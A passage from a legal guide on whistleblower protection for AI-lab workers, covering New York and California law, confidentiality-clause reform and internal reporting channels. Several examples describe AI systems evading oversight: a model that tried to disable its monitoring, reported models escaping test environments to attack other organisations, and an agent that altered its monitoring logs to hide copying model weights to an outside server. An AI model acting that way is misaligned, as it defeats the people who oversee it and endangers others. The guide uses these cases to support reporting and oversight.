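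An employee covered by California's law has some advantages in court over a New York worker. Under the section published by FindLaw, the employee has to show only that the protected report was a contributing factor in the employer's action. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. New York's Section 740 has no equivalent rule. California also lets the employee seek a quick court order, and the judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage colleagues from speaking up. The employee does not have to go to a supervisor first.

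*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, published by Tech Policy Press, criticizes the law for lacking a proper time limit and set of remedies. LawAI adds that California's penalty for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaches of the law's other duties.

A safety researcher in San Francisco may lose protection by reporting to James instead of California's attorney general. The frontier provision protects reports to a federal authority or to "the Attorney General", which in a California statute presumably means California's. The general law covers reports to "a government or law enforcement agency", which could include James's office, but it protects only reports about violations of law.

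### The federal bill

Congress has not enacted a whistleblower law for AI workers. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025 with five cosponsors from both parties, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, according to the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, shows no action since then. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

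Gitau and colleagues explain that the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, make retaliation easier to prove, and provide for double back pay. Workers would generally have six years to sue, three times as long as under New York law.

It would still give little protection to someone who reports a concern to James. As drafted, it covers reports of violations of federal law but not state law, and Gitau and colleagues recommend adding state attorneys general to the list of recipients. They also found that it lacks some protections Section 740 already provides, including those for workers who refuse to take part in illegal conduct and workers whose employer threatens their immigration status. The House's draft Great American AI Act would also affect how employers treat workers who raise AI concerns, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive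 Federal AI Framework* (2026), but it is not law either.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a lab is about to train the successor to a model that repeatedly tried to disable its monitoring during tests. The plan breaks no law and follows the lab's framework. A safety researcher in New York who raises an objection with a manager can still rely on Section 740 if they reasonably believe the training run poses a substantial and specific danger to the public.

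The difficulty is showing that the danger is "specific". Logs from the earlier model and evidence that the lab has not fixed the monitoring would support the researcher much better than a general belief that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *Spiegel* and *Ophir* offer little guidance because one concerned hotel hazards and the other an alleged crime. A New York court might look to cases under the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees. Gitau and colleagues note that the federal act uses the same phrase, "substantial and specific danger", and has three decades of case law.

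The engineer who uploaded the test schedule did not tell a manager first. Section 740 does not require workers to give their names, so anonymity alone does not remove the protection, but failing to tell a manager might. The engineer's best argument is that an exception applies because the supervisor, who ordered the shortened tests, already knew about them and would not restore the missing weeks. An earlier refusal to extend the testing would support this. If another department made the decision and the engineer's supervisor had never heard of it, the exception would not apply.

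An engineer who wants to stay anonymous inside the company as well could send a supervisor an unsigned message and wait for a response before using the portal. The statute requires the worker to bring the problem to a supervisor's attention but doesn't require a signature. The engineer should keep proof of having sent the message. If the case reaches court, however, the lab can argue that it didn't know who made the report and so could not have fired the engineer for making it.

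Giving the schedule to a journalist is much riskier. Neither a journalist nor a private organization that evaluates AI models is a supervisor or a public body. The engineer could argue that talking to either one counts as "objecting" to the practice, since that part of Section 740 names no recipient. A court would probably reject that argument because accepting it would make the limits on recipients pointless. California's frontier provisions do not expressly protect public disclosure either, even when the danger is imminent.

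An engineer who complained to a manager in March and spoke to a reporter in April still has protection for the March complaint. If the lab fires the engineer in May, the two sides will dispute whether the complaint or the leak was the reason. Emails that managers sent each other before the leak could decide the case.

Section 740 also protects workers who make a reasonable mistake about the law. For example, after an intruder copies a lab's model weights, an engineer might tell a manager that the lab has illegally failed to report a critical safety incident. A theft that injures nobody does not count as one, but the complaint is still protected if the engineer reasonably believed that it did. California's general whistleblower law works the same way. A state appeals court held that an employee with a mistaken legal theory needed only reasonable cause to believe that the employer had violated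 a statute, according to CDF Labor Law's *Mistaken Legal Theory Still Triggers Whistleblower Protection* (2025).

An engineer who has read only a short summary of the RAISE Act could easily make this mistake, but the lawyer who wrote the lab's incident-reporting procedure would find it much harder to show that the same mistake was reasonable. The lab cannot defeat the engineer's claim just by proving that it had no duty to report the theft.

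## How to revise confidentiality and separation agreements

An engineer with good evidence and legal protection may still keep quiet because of a contract. Many technology workers promise not to share confidential information with "any third party", which includes Attorney General James. Companies can fix this with a carve-out, a clause stating that a confidentiality duty does not stop anyone from reporting to the authorities. A carve-out for federal agencies alone is not enough, because James asked for reports of state as well as federal violations, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*.

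### OpenAI's exit agreements and what changed

The best-known dispute over such contracts in the AI industry began in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers and risked losing his vested equity. After the press coverage that Sayidali and colleagues mention, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's equity. It also removed the lifelong non-disparagement promise from its standard exit papers and released most former employees who had signed it from that promise.

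That July, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to waive their right to government whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before talking to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

In a similar dispute at Google DeepMind in November 2026, employees objected to clauses that restrict criticism of the company for life, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google said that it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed new hires' contracts, but researchers wanted it to change the old agreements too. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) places the dispute in DeepMind's London labs, so American law may not govern those contracts.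 The same practical problem exists in New York, because a former employee who still has the old contract has no reason to know that the company has stopped using it.

### Which rules bind a private company

No New York statute specifies what an AI company's confidentiality agreement must say about safety reports. Other rules limit the wording, and most apply to both public and private companies.

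| Rule | Does it bind a private AI company? | What can happen if the wording is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | A court can refuse to enforce the clause |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Yes, for reports to the SEC | The SEC can seek a penalty, even if the company never enforced the clause |
| Federal trade secret notice | Yes, in confidentiality contracts made or updated after May 11, 2016 | The company loses some remedies against a worker who received no notice |
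| Federal labor law | Yes, for most employees who are not supervisors | The National Labor Relations Board can order the company to withdraw the clause |
| California's frontier AI law | Only if it is a frontier developer with covered employees | An employee can sue and recover legal fees |
| California's limits on separation agreements | Yes, for California employees | The clause is unenforceable |

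It is good practice for a company to name the Attorney General in its carve-out, extend the carve-out to dangers that involve no violation of law, and write to everyone who signed an older version of the agreement, but no New York rule expressly requires these steps.

Courts have long refused to enforce contracts that conflict with public policy, including promises to hide wrongdoing from the authorities. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), a federal appeals court in Boston upheld an order that barred a drug company from using settlement terms to keep employees from talking to the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. New York's General Obligations Law contains a similar rule, but only for discrimination. An employment contract can't prevent someone from disclosing facts about a future discrimination claim unless it tells them they may still speak to certain authorities, including the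 Attorney General.

A court would probably refuse to enforce a confidentiality clause against an engineer who told James about a suspected RAISE Act violation. The result is harder to predict if the engineer reported a dangerous but lawful training run. Either way, the engineer would learn whether the clause was enforceable only after the company sued, and the lawsuit could itself be retaliation under Section 740.

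### SEC Rule 21F-17 and its penalties

The SEC has penalized companies for contract wording alone. Under its Rule 21F-17, "no person" may do anything to keep someone from contacting the agency's staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report, or threatening to, breaks the rule. Once an employee has contacted SEC staff, the rule (*Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* in the eCFR) also lets the staff talk to that employee without asking the company's lawyer first.

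The phrase "no person" in SEC Rule 21F-17 includes private companies. A private lab sells securities when it raises money from investors, and lying to those investors can be securities fraud. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee* notes that the SEC's whistleblower program may cover a private company that has filed a Form D, the notice of a securities sale exempt from public registration. The firm represents whistleblowers, but the SEC's record supports its broad reading. In September 2023 the SEC announced its first Rule 21F-17 settlement with a privately held company, according to the law firm Duane Morris.

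That company was Monolith Resources, one of two discussed in JD Supra's *Implications of Two Recent SEC Enforcement Actions*. Its separation agreements let departing employees file complaints with government agencies, but made them give up any money they might receive for doing so. Monolith paid $225,000, according to Carlton Fields' *Juggling Act*.

Foot Locker used much the same wording. Its separation agreements allowed departing staff to file charges with the SEC and with state and local agencies, but in return for severance pay, staff agreed that they were "waiving the right to receive any award of monetary or other benefits" from the resulting case. About 148 people signed between July 2020 and June 2024. *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) states that the SEC knew of no attempt to enforce the waiver and of nobody who had stayed silent because of it. Foot Locker still paid $148,000.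 It had begun removing the waiver before the SEC contacted it, but had failed to update all its templates.

Less than two weeks after Monolith's settlement, the commercial real estate firm CBRE paid $375,000, according to the law blog Workforce Bulletin. To receive severance pay, CBRE's departing employees had to state that they had not filed a complaint against the company with any government agency, so someone who had already gone to the SEC would have had to lie or lose the money.

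The investment firm D. E. Shaw paid far more, a $10 million penalty, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Employers Should Review Confidentiality Policies and Severance Agreements*. Its employment agreements barred staff from giving confidential information to outsiders, with no exception for whistleblowers. The SEC imposed the penalty even though D. E. Shaw had already taken steps to fix its older agreements, according to a version of the article on JD Supra.

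Foot Locker's penalty works out to $1,000 per agreement, and Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) suggests that rate could become a benchmark. At that rate, a lab with 600 faulty agreements would pay $600,000, but D. E. Shaw's penalty is a reason to budget for more.

The SEC is bringing fewer of these cases. It brought five in its 2023 fiscal year, about a quarter of the total since 2015, by Debevoise's count at the time. Foot Locker's settlement was the first since January 2025. But the SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty, so a separation agreement signed this month could still lead to one under the next administration. Some lawyers also argue that the SEC had no authority to adopt the rule. National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024) cites a federal decision in New York that rejected a challenge, so a company would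 be unwise to draft its contracts as if the rule were invalid.

Rule 21F-17 doesn't protect reports to James. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Justice Department and the Internal Revenue Service have similar rules, according to the law firm BakerHostetler. Writing one carve-out that covers every authority is simpler than tracking which agency has which rule.

### The trade secret notice

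Model weights, training methods and unpublished test results can all be trade secrets. But the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter makes people immune from liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose such secrets in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include a trade secret in a sealed court filing, which the public can't read.

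This immunity covers only suspected violations of law, so an engineer who reports a dangerous but lawful experiment may not have it. It does not address claims for breach of contract, and it does not excuse someone who breaks into a restricted system to get the evidence.

An employer must describe the immunity in any employee contract that governs confidential information. For this purpose, "employee" includes contractors and consultants, so a freelance red-teamer's contract needs the notice too. The contract can instead refer to a policy that the company has given the worker and that explains how to report suspected violations.

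A company that leaves out the notice can still sue a worker who steals its secrets, but it can't recover exemplary damages or legal fees from that worker under the federal statute. Exemplary damages punish willful and malicious theft and can be up to twice the ordinary damages. If a former engineer sold a training method to a competitor and caused $2 million in harm, the missing notice could cost the lab up to $4 million in exemplary damages.

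A short summary of the immunity may be enough, but the law firm Fisher Phillips warned that courts had not tested one and that an employee might object to any wording other than the statute's. It suggested that cautious employers attach the whole provision to their policy.

### Labor law and California's limits

Federal labor law protects employees at most private companies, with or without a union, when they discuss their working conditions with one another. It does not cover supervisors or independent contractors. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer broke this law merely by offering severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The Board's positions often change with its membership, so a company should check the current rule before it relies on such terms. Working conditions plainly include the safety team's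 80-hour weeks, but probably not the risk that a model might help someone build a weapon, so a researcher who warns of that risk would have to look to other laws for protection.

California limits frontier developers more directly. Under the statute published by FindLaw, they may not make or enforce a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making reports protected by the state's frontier AI law. Those include reports to the authorities, to managers, and to certain colleagues with power to investigate. They also may not use a contract to block reports protected by the state's general whistleblower law.

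A frontier developer must also notify covered employees of these rights. It can do so by posting a notice at each workplace, giving new employees an equivalent notice and sending one periodically to remote workers. Alternatively, it can send every covered employee a written notice at least once a year and get an acknowledgment from each.

California's rules on separation agreements apply well beyond AI. The California Government Code bars terms that prohibit a departing employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. A non-disparagement clause that restricts talk about workplace conditions must include, in substance, a prescribed sentence that begins "Nothing in this agreement prevents you from discussing or disclosing information about unlawful acts". The severance amount can stay confidential, but an employer that asks for a general release of claims must tell the employee about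 the right to consult a lawyer, according to the law firm AALRR.

Current employees have a related right to discuss their working conditions. California Labor Code *Section 232.5* (2023) bars employers from making employees waive this right, but does not permit employees to disclose trade secrets.

### A faulty clause and a corrected one

The first clause below is invented, but it combines terms of the kinds that caused trouble in these cases.

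> Employee will never disclose Confidential Information to any third party or disparage the Company. Employee will notify the Legal Department before responding to any government agency. Employee confirms that they have filed no complaint against the Company and waives any award from a government proceeding. Employee will return all Company documents and list everyone who has received a copy.

A corrected version might read as follows. A lawyer will need to adapt it to the company and add California's sentence where that state's law requires it.

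> You will keep the Company's confidential information confidential. Nothing in this agreement or any Company policy stops you from reporting a possible violation of law, or a danger to public health or safety, to any federal, state or local authority, including the New York Attorney General. You may give an authority information and documents, testify, and accept an award. You do not need the Company's permission and do not have to tell the Company. These reporting rights do not cover privileged legal communications unless the law allows you to disclose them. When you leave, you will return the Company's documents and devices, but you do not have to say whether you have contacted an authority or what you gave it. You are not liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected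 violation of law, or in a court filing made under seal. If you sue over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation, you may give the trade secret to your lawyer and use it in the case, provided that you file any document containing it under seal and disclose it only under a court order.

**Outside reports.** The carve-out overrides company policies as well as the agreement, because a strict handbook could otherwise restore the ban. It names the Attorney General so that an engineer who has read the alert doesn't have to work out whether "authority" includes her office. It also covers dangers that break no law. James asked to hear about these, and the trade secret immunity doesn't cover reports of them.

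**Notice to the employer.** A worker who must tell the legal department before reporting to a public body cannot report confidentially. In the SEC's first case under Rule 21F-17, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form under which witnesses could be disciplined for discussing an internal investigation with outsiders without the legal department's approval. Section 740 normally protects a report to a public body only if the worker has tried to tell a supervisor. A company should not turn that condition of protection into a contractual duty, but it can encourage internal reports in a separate policy.

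The faulty clause also applies when an agency calls an employee first. The company can offer that employee a lawyer, as long as it makes clear that accepting is optional.

**Past complaints and awards.** The corrected version drops the statement that the employee has filed no complaint, for the reason CBRE's case illustrates, and lets the employee keep an award. A company can still ask a departing employee to release personal claims, such as a disputed bonus, to the extent the law allows, but the release should not cover whistleblower awards from government programs.

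**Non-disparagement.** A report to the Attorney General will nearly always disparage the company, so an unlimited promise not to disparage it conflicts with the carve-out. The corrected clause omits that promise. If a company wants one from a departing executive, it could limit the promise to knowingly false statements and set an end date. It should not make vested equity depend on signing, because that condition turned OpenAI's exit agreements into a public dispute.

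A carve-out for reports to authorities does not give anyone the right to criticize the company in a newspaper or a book. Meta enforced a non-disparagement promise against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director who published a critical memoir in 2025. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that she may not promote the book and had to retract disparaging comments, although her publisher could continue to promote it. Her lawyers say that Meta has monitored her speech and associations. The signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter wanted AI companies to exempt criticism about risk from such promises. Whether to do so in New York remains largely the company's choice, subject to labor law, but Meta's case suggests that successfully enforcing such a promise can bring bad publicity.

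**Return of documents.** A company may ask for its laptops and files back. Requiring a worker to list everyone who received the files is riskier, because a truthful answer could reveal a report to the Attorney General. It is less clear whether a worker may keep copies as evidence, so a company should get legal advice before it disciplines or sues someone for taking them.

### What a company can still protect

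AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. According to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, they are increasingly filing trade secret lawsuits because they compete fiercely for engineers and have relatively little other intellectual property protection for their technology. An exception for reports to authorities leaves almost all of this protection in place. A company can still sue an engineer who takes its training code to a competitor.

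Model weights are the most valuable secret at many labs, but a worker seldom needs them to prove a violation. The engineer in the earlier example could upload a two-page schedule to show that the lab cut its testing. A contractual threat against anyone who gives "model information" to the authorities would cover that schedule too. The company can protect the weights better by limiting who can copy them and logging each attempt. An outright ban on giving weights to an authority is legally uncertain, because the trade secret immunity makes no exception for especially valuable secrets.

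Security details need similar care. An engineer may have to describe an unpatched flaw to show that a company's safeguards are inadequate, but the description could also help an intruder. The company can forbid staff to publish such details or send them to outsiders who have no authority to investigate. It can recommend a secure channel for reports to the authorities and ask workers to mark the sensitive passages.

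The company has the strongest basis for an exception for privileged legal advice. Rule 21F-17 exempts agreements about certain information related to a lawyer's representation of a client. But the exception should stay narrow, because a contract that labels every safety review "privileged" will discourage workers from reporting test results that no privilege protects.

Personal data is different because it belongs to users and colleagues who have not agreed to its release. A worker reporting a chatbot's dangerous advice could usually remove names and account numbers from the transcripts. A company can suggest this in its reporting policy, with an example, but should not make it a condition of reporting. Sometimes the personal data is the evidence, as when a lab has kept Social Security numbers it promised to erase.

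### The review in five steps

1. **Stop enforcing the old terms.** This comes first because it takes only an instruction to the people who could use them. They include human resources, the staff who manage equity, and outside lawyers. One senior lawyer should approve any warning letter to a current or former worker, since a mere threat can violate Rule 21F-17. The lawyer should also check letters that the company has already sent and withdraw any threat that covers reports to authorities.

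2. **List every document that restricts speech.** Debevoise's list after the Foot Locker case includes employment, separation, equity, retention, settlement and consulting agreements, codes of conduct, handbooks and training materials. It also includes releases and tender documents for investors. An AI company should check the papers that employees sign when they sell private shares, as well as contracts for red-teaming and for early access to unreleased models. For each document, it should record the dates of use and who signed it.

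3. **Find the risky clauses.** A search for "third party", "disparage", "complaint", "award", "notify" and "forfeit" will catch many of them. Someone then has to read the rest. A training slide that tells staff to "send all regulators to Legal" contains none of those words but could still discourage a report. Definitions need attention too, because an agreement that counts "safety concerns" as confidential information can silence people without a separate ban.

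4. **Redraft the wording and retire the old templates.** A good carve-out in the handbook may not rescue a bad clause in a separation agreement, so the company should correct each document. It should then remove earlier versions from shared folders, signing software and the files of recruiters and outside law firms. Foot Locker's experience shows why this deserves a named person and a final check. Updating an employment contract from before May 2016 also brings in the trade secret notice.

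5. **Notify people who signed old versions.** The company should write to current staff, former staff and contractors, using personal addresses for those who have left. The letter should identify the old terms, say that the company will not enforce them against reports to authorities, and confirm that a report will not affect severance or vested equity. It should also say that the recipient can keep a government award. It shouldn't ask recipients whether they have made a report, or require them to sign a new release to benefit from the change. The company should keep a copy of the letter and a record of delivery, and try again when one comes back unopened.

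## How to receive and investigate concerns inside the company

A New York worker who wants Section 740's protection must normally tell a supervisor before going to the Attorney General, so a company will often hear about a problem before she does. Neither Section 740 nor the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the company to set up a reporting channel. But the RAISE Act requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow these processes. If a developer promises in its framework to answer every hotline report within three days, it breaks the Act by taking ten.

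### Whether internal channels work

The best-known study is *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. They obtained records of more than a million internal reports at over 900 US public companies from NAVEX, a vendor of reporting hotlines, and compared how heavily each company used its system with the fines and lawsuits it later faced. Companies with more reports had fewer fines and lawsuits. In a 2018 version of the paper, an increase in use of one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth, was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 percent less in settlements over three years.

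A busy hotline is therefore not a sign of a badly run company. But the study was not an experiment, and companies that obey the law may also be more likely to encourage staff to speak up. Every company in the data had bought a hotline, so the study can't show what happens at companies without one. Most hotline reports are ordinary workplace complaints, and a dispute over whether a model is safe to release is harder to resolve than a false expense claim.

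The evidence is less reassuring for the person reporting. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), from a nonprofit that advises AI insiders, cites SEC figures showing that insiders had reported internally first in 75 percent of successful cases in 2021 and in 95 percent of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. The two percentages describe different groups, so they can't be used to calculate the odds of retaliation. Employers also can't retaliate over reports they never learn about. Still, the figures help explain why the National Whistleblower Center advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's lawyers.

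A worker in New York who follows that advice can lose Section 740's protection. By contrast, under the Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* decision, someone who reports securities fraud only inside the company gets no protection from the retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main federal law on SEC whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a lab misled investors about its testing therefore has good reason to tell a manager and the SEC at nearly the same time, and the company should not treat the outside report as disloyalty.

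### What California requires

California's Labor Code, as published by FindLaw, requires every large frontier developer to have an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously to report catastrophic dangers and violations of the state's frontier AI law. The developer must update the person who made the report every month on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

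This exception keeps an accused executive out of the quarterly briefing but does not expressly stop that executive from running the channel. The statute requires only a "reasonable" process and, as LawAI points out, does not define the word. A company could put its in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, in charge of the channel, or someone who may later be the subject of a complaint.

LawAI also found that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but the ban on retaliation protects only an employee with reasonable cause for their belief. Someone could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under that section if the company fired them. A company can fix this in its own policy by promising not to retaliate against anyone who reports in good faith.

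### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI published a three-page policy in October 2024, before any other frontier AI company, and replaced it in January 2026 with the much longer *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, covering breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. The table gives the December 2025 version, which Anthropic has since revised.

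| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Misconduct, including legal and policy violations, and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who can report | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services | Employees and board members; apparently also research partners and outside evaluators |
| Who receives reports | Managers, human resources, lawyers or the Compliance team, which runs the hotline | The Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan |
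| Anonymous reports | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, through NAVEX |
| Complaints about senior people | A conflict check before assigning misconduct reports, but no separate route | Reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to Anthropic's president |
| Checks on the system | None stated | Monitoring, with internal and external reviews |

Other companies had disclosed less. AIWI found in December 2025 that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published either nothing or only fragments. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records that Alibaba's code of ethics sends reports to a compliance officer and promises protection from retaliation, while the Chinese developer Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions in the institute's survey. Job applicants and outside experts can't check an unpublished policy, even if it is a good one.

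OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from safety concerns. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances. For a safety concern, Compliance staff and technical experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can escalate the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for this review and does not consider it a formal investigation.

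That division will be harder to maintain from January 1. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its plan for managing severe risks, as an example of a safety concern. If that plan serves as its framework under the RAISE Act, noncompliance is also a violation of law, which OpenAI classifies as misconduct. Such reports should get the full investigation, and a company copying OpenAI's two tracks should state which one applies when a concern fits both.

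AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company and judges that it significantly or partly addresses 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The review also identifies gaps. OpenAI does not commit to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to officers and directors that California requires, although it may provide them in practice. It also does not explain how someone can appeal or how independent the Compliance team is of executives.

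OpenAI also tells staff that they may report to an outside authority without notifying the company first. The promise is sensible, but it doesn't change Section 740, so a New York engineer who relies on it may lose the statute's protection even if OpenAI's promise still applies. AIWI notes that an internal policy generally creates no enforceable rights unless it states them and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. A company with New York staff should explain Section 740's notice condition beside any similar promise.

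### Choices in designing a channel

The people who receive reports need enough authority to act on them and no stake in what an investigation finds. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report carried by Business Standard, says that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that staff were not monitoring new models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organizations, including the AI startup Hugging Face.

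The warning had reached the top of the company, so a better hotline alone would not have helped. The employees lacked a reviewer who was not responsible for the release date. A lab could let its head of compliance pause a test for 48 hours, and could require the chief executive to give written reasons for overruling the pause.

Some complaints will concern the chief executive or the head of compliance. The channel should send these to an independent director without a manager choosing which ones to forward. The same director can hear appeals from people who think the company closed their case too early. The board should get a short description of each complaint, because a quarterly total wouldn't show, for example, that four of nine complaints concerned the same model.

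Many workers will distrust an internal channel that requires a name when James's portal does not. But anonymity is hard to keep in a small team. If 12 people had access to a test and only three objected to it, an accurate report narrows the search even if it is unsigned. LawAI warns that companies can probably identify many internal reporters, and that California's law does not explicitly forbid them to try. Limiting the channel to covered employees further reduces the number of people who could have sent a report.

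A company's rules should forbid anyone, including executives, from trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, used the bank's security staff to try to identify the author of anonymous letters about a senior hire. In 2018 New York's Department of Financial Services, which now houses DIGIT, fined the bank $15 million over the attempt.

Company chat is poorly suited to confidential reports because administrators can read it and intruders may be able to. Business Standard reports that outside security researchers found bugs that let them see OpenAI employees' internal communications. A separate web form that needs no company login is safer, and the system should remove author names from uploaded files. It should also give each person who submits a report a code for reading replies, so the company can send monthly updates even to those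 who leave no contact details.

A form without a login also lets contractors report concerns. OpenAI asks its extended workforce to report to their own employer first unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. That makes sense for a complaint about a cleaning company's payroll, but a freelance red-teamer hired through an agency should be able to contact the lab directly about a dangerous model, since the agency may be reluctant to upset its client.

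Reviewers need technical help to judge such a report. A lawyer may not know whether a gap in an agent's activity log is a software fault or a sign that the agent hid something. Debevoise recommends putting AI expertise on the investigation team or hiring consultants who have it. A lab could keep a list of about ten engineers from different teams, so that nobody reviews their own model. It could also sign a confidentiality agreement with an outside expert before it needs the expert's help.

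The company should also decide in advance what its staff may tell outside evaluators. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three attribute their firing to speaking out on safety or working with outside researchers, which OpenAI denies. According to Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), one of them, Jasmine Wang, says she accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes. Koch helps lead AIWI, and the article takes the researchers' side. Whether or not Wang's account is accurate, colleagues who hear it may hesitate to report their own mistakes.

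Workers also need to know that the channel exists. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employer's policy, though it gives no figures. A company can check whether this is true of its own staff with a short anonymous survey. It should also tell New York workers whether reporting to the hotline counts as telling a supervisor. An outside hotline operator lacks the authority that makes someone a supervisor under Section 740. The safest arrangement is to pass each report promptly to a manager who can correct the problem, to record the time, and to promise in the policy to treat the report as notice to a supervisor.

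### A report from intake to closure

Suppose the engineer who found one week of testing instead of the four promised in the framework had sent the schedule to the lab's hotline rather than the portal. The intake officer should log the time, acknowledge the report the same day and ask whether the engineer is willing to answer questions. The officer then needs to decide whether anyone is in danger, whether the facts could amount to a critical safety incident, who is accused, and which evidence might disappear.

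Vague or angry reports deserve the same treatment. As Debevoise notes, one valid concern in an otherwise baseless complaint can create a serious risk if nobody investigates it. If someone writes "You people are lying about the tests," politely asking which tests they mean may produce an allegation specific enough to investigate.

The person accused here is the head of product releases, so nobody who works for that person should investigate. The lab could assign a compliance officer and an engineer from another model team, and have both confirm in writing that they had no part in the release. Before these investigators interview anyone, technical staff should copy the schedule's edit history, the test results and the messages approving the launch. If the release has not happened yet, someone outside the product team should decide whether to hold it.

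Investigators can easily expose a source by asking for the exact document the source sent. It is better to request the schedules for the last five models from everyone who handles them. Investigators should avoid asking witnesses to identify who made the report, and should never tell witnesses not to speak to the authorities. A lawyer who conducts an interview should explain at the start that they represent the company, not the employee, and that the company can decide to disclose what the employee tells them.

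The investigators should then write a finding for each allegation. In this case, they might find that the lab ran seven days of tests instead of the 28 it promised in its framework, and that the release manager knew this. The lawyers can address whether this broke the RAISE Act in a separate document. The lab still has to complete the tests and correct any false statement, and it should assign each task to a named person with a deadline.

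When the case closes, the company should give the engineer a specific answer through the hotline, such as "We confirmed the shortfall, and the remaining tests will finish by February 12." If it rejects a concern, it should explain why. Debevoise recommends telling whistleblowers about costs and competing priorities, when appropriate, because they may have a valid concern without knowing what else the company had to weigh. An engineer who hears only "we have addressed your concern" has little reason to believe it and can still go to James.

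Slow answers have the same effect. A case may well take three months, but the company should update the reporter during that time. OpenAI also says it may contact people 30 to 45 days after closing certain cases, including retaliation complaints, to ask whether they need support or have faced retaliation.

The case file should show when the company learned each fact, who made each decision and why. The company should store the reporter's identity separately and restrict access to it, so that a director or an outside expert can read the findings without learning who raised the concern.

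A company should consider hiring outside lawyers if a report accuses a senior executive or the legal department, alleges a crime, or has already reached a regulator. Most complaints do not need them. Debevoise also suggests involving counsel before taking any action against the person who raised the concern, including cutting off access to systems or offices. An outside firm can add some independence and strengthen a claim of privilege. But it works for whoever hires it, so in a case about the chief executive, independent directors should choose the firm and receive its findings.

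### The 72-hour and 24-hour limits in practice

An ordinary investigation is too slow for a critical safety incident. Suppose that at 9:00 on Monday, January 11, 2027, an engineer reports that an AI agent doing routine work inside a frontier lab altered the logs used to monitor it. By 15:00 on Tuesday, reviewers have found that the agent was hiding attempts to copy model weights to an outside server, and that this was not a test of deception. These facts are enough for a reasonable belief that the lab has had a critical safety incident.

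| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, January 11, 9:00 | The engineer reports; the earliest start of the 72 hours on these facts |
| Tuesday, January 12, 15:00 | Reviewers have enough facts for a reasonable belief |
| Thursday, January 14, 9:00 | The 72 hours end if the engineer's knowledge counts as the lab's |
| Friday, January 15, 15:00 | The 72 hours end if they began with the reviewers' finding |

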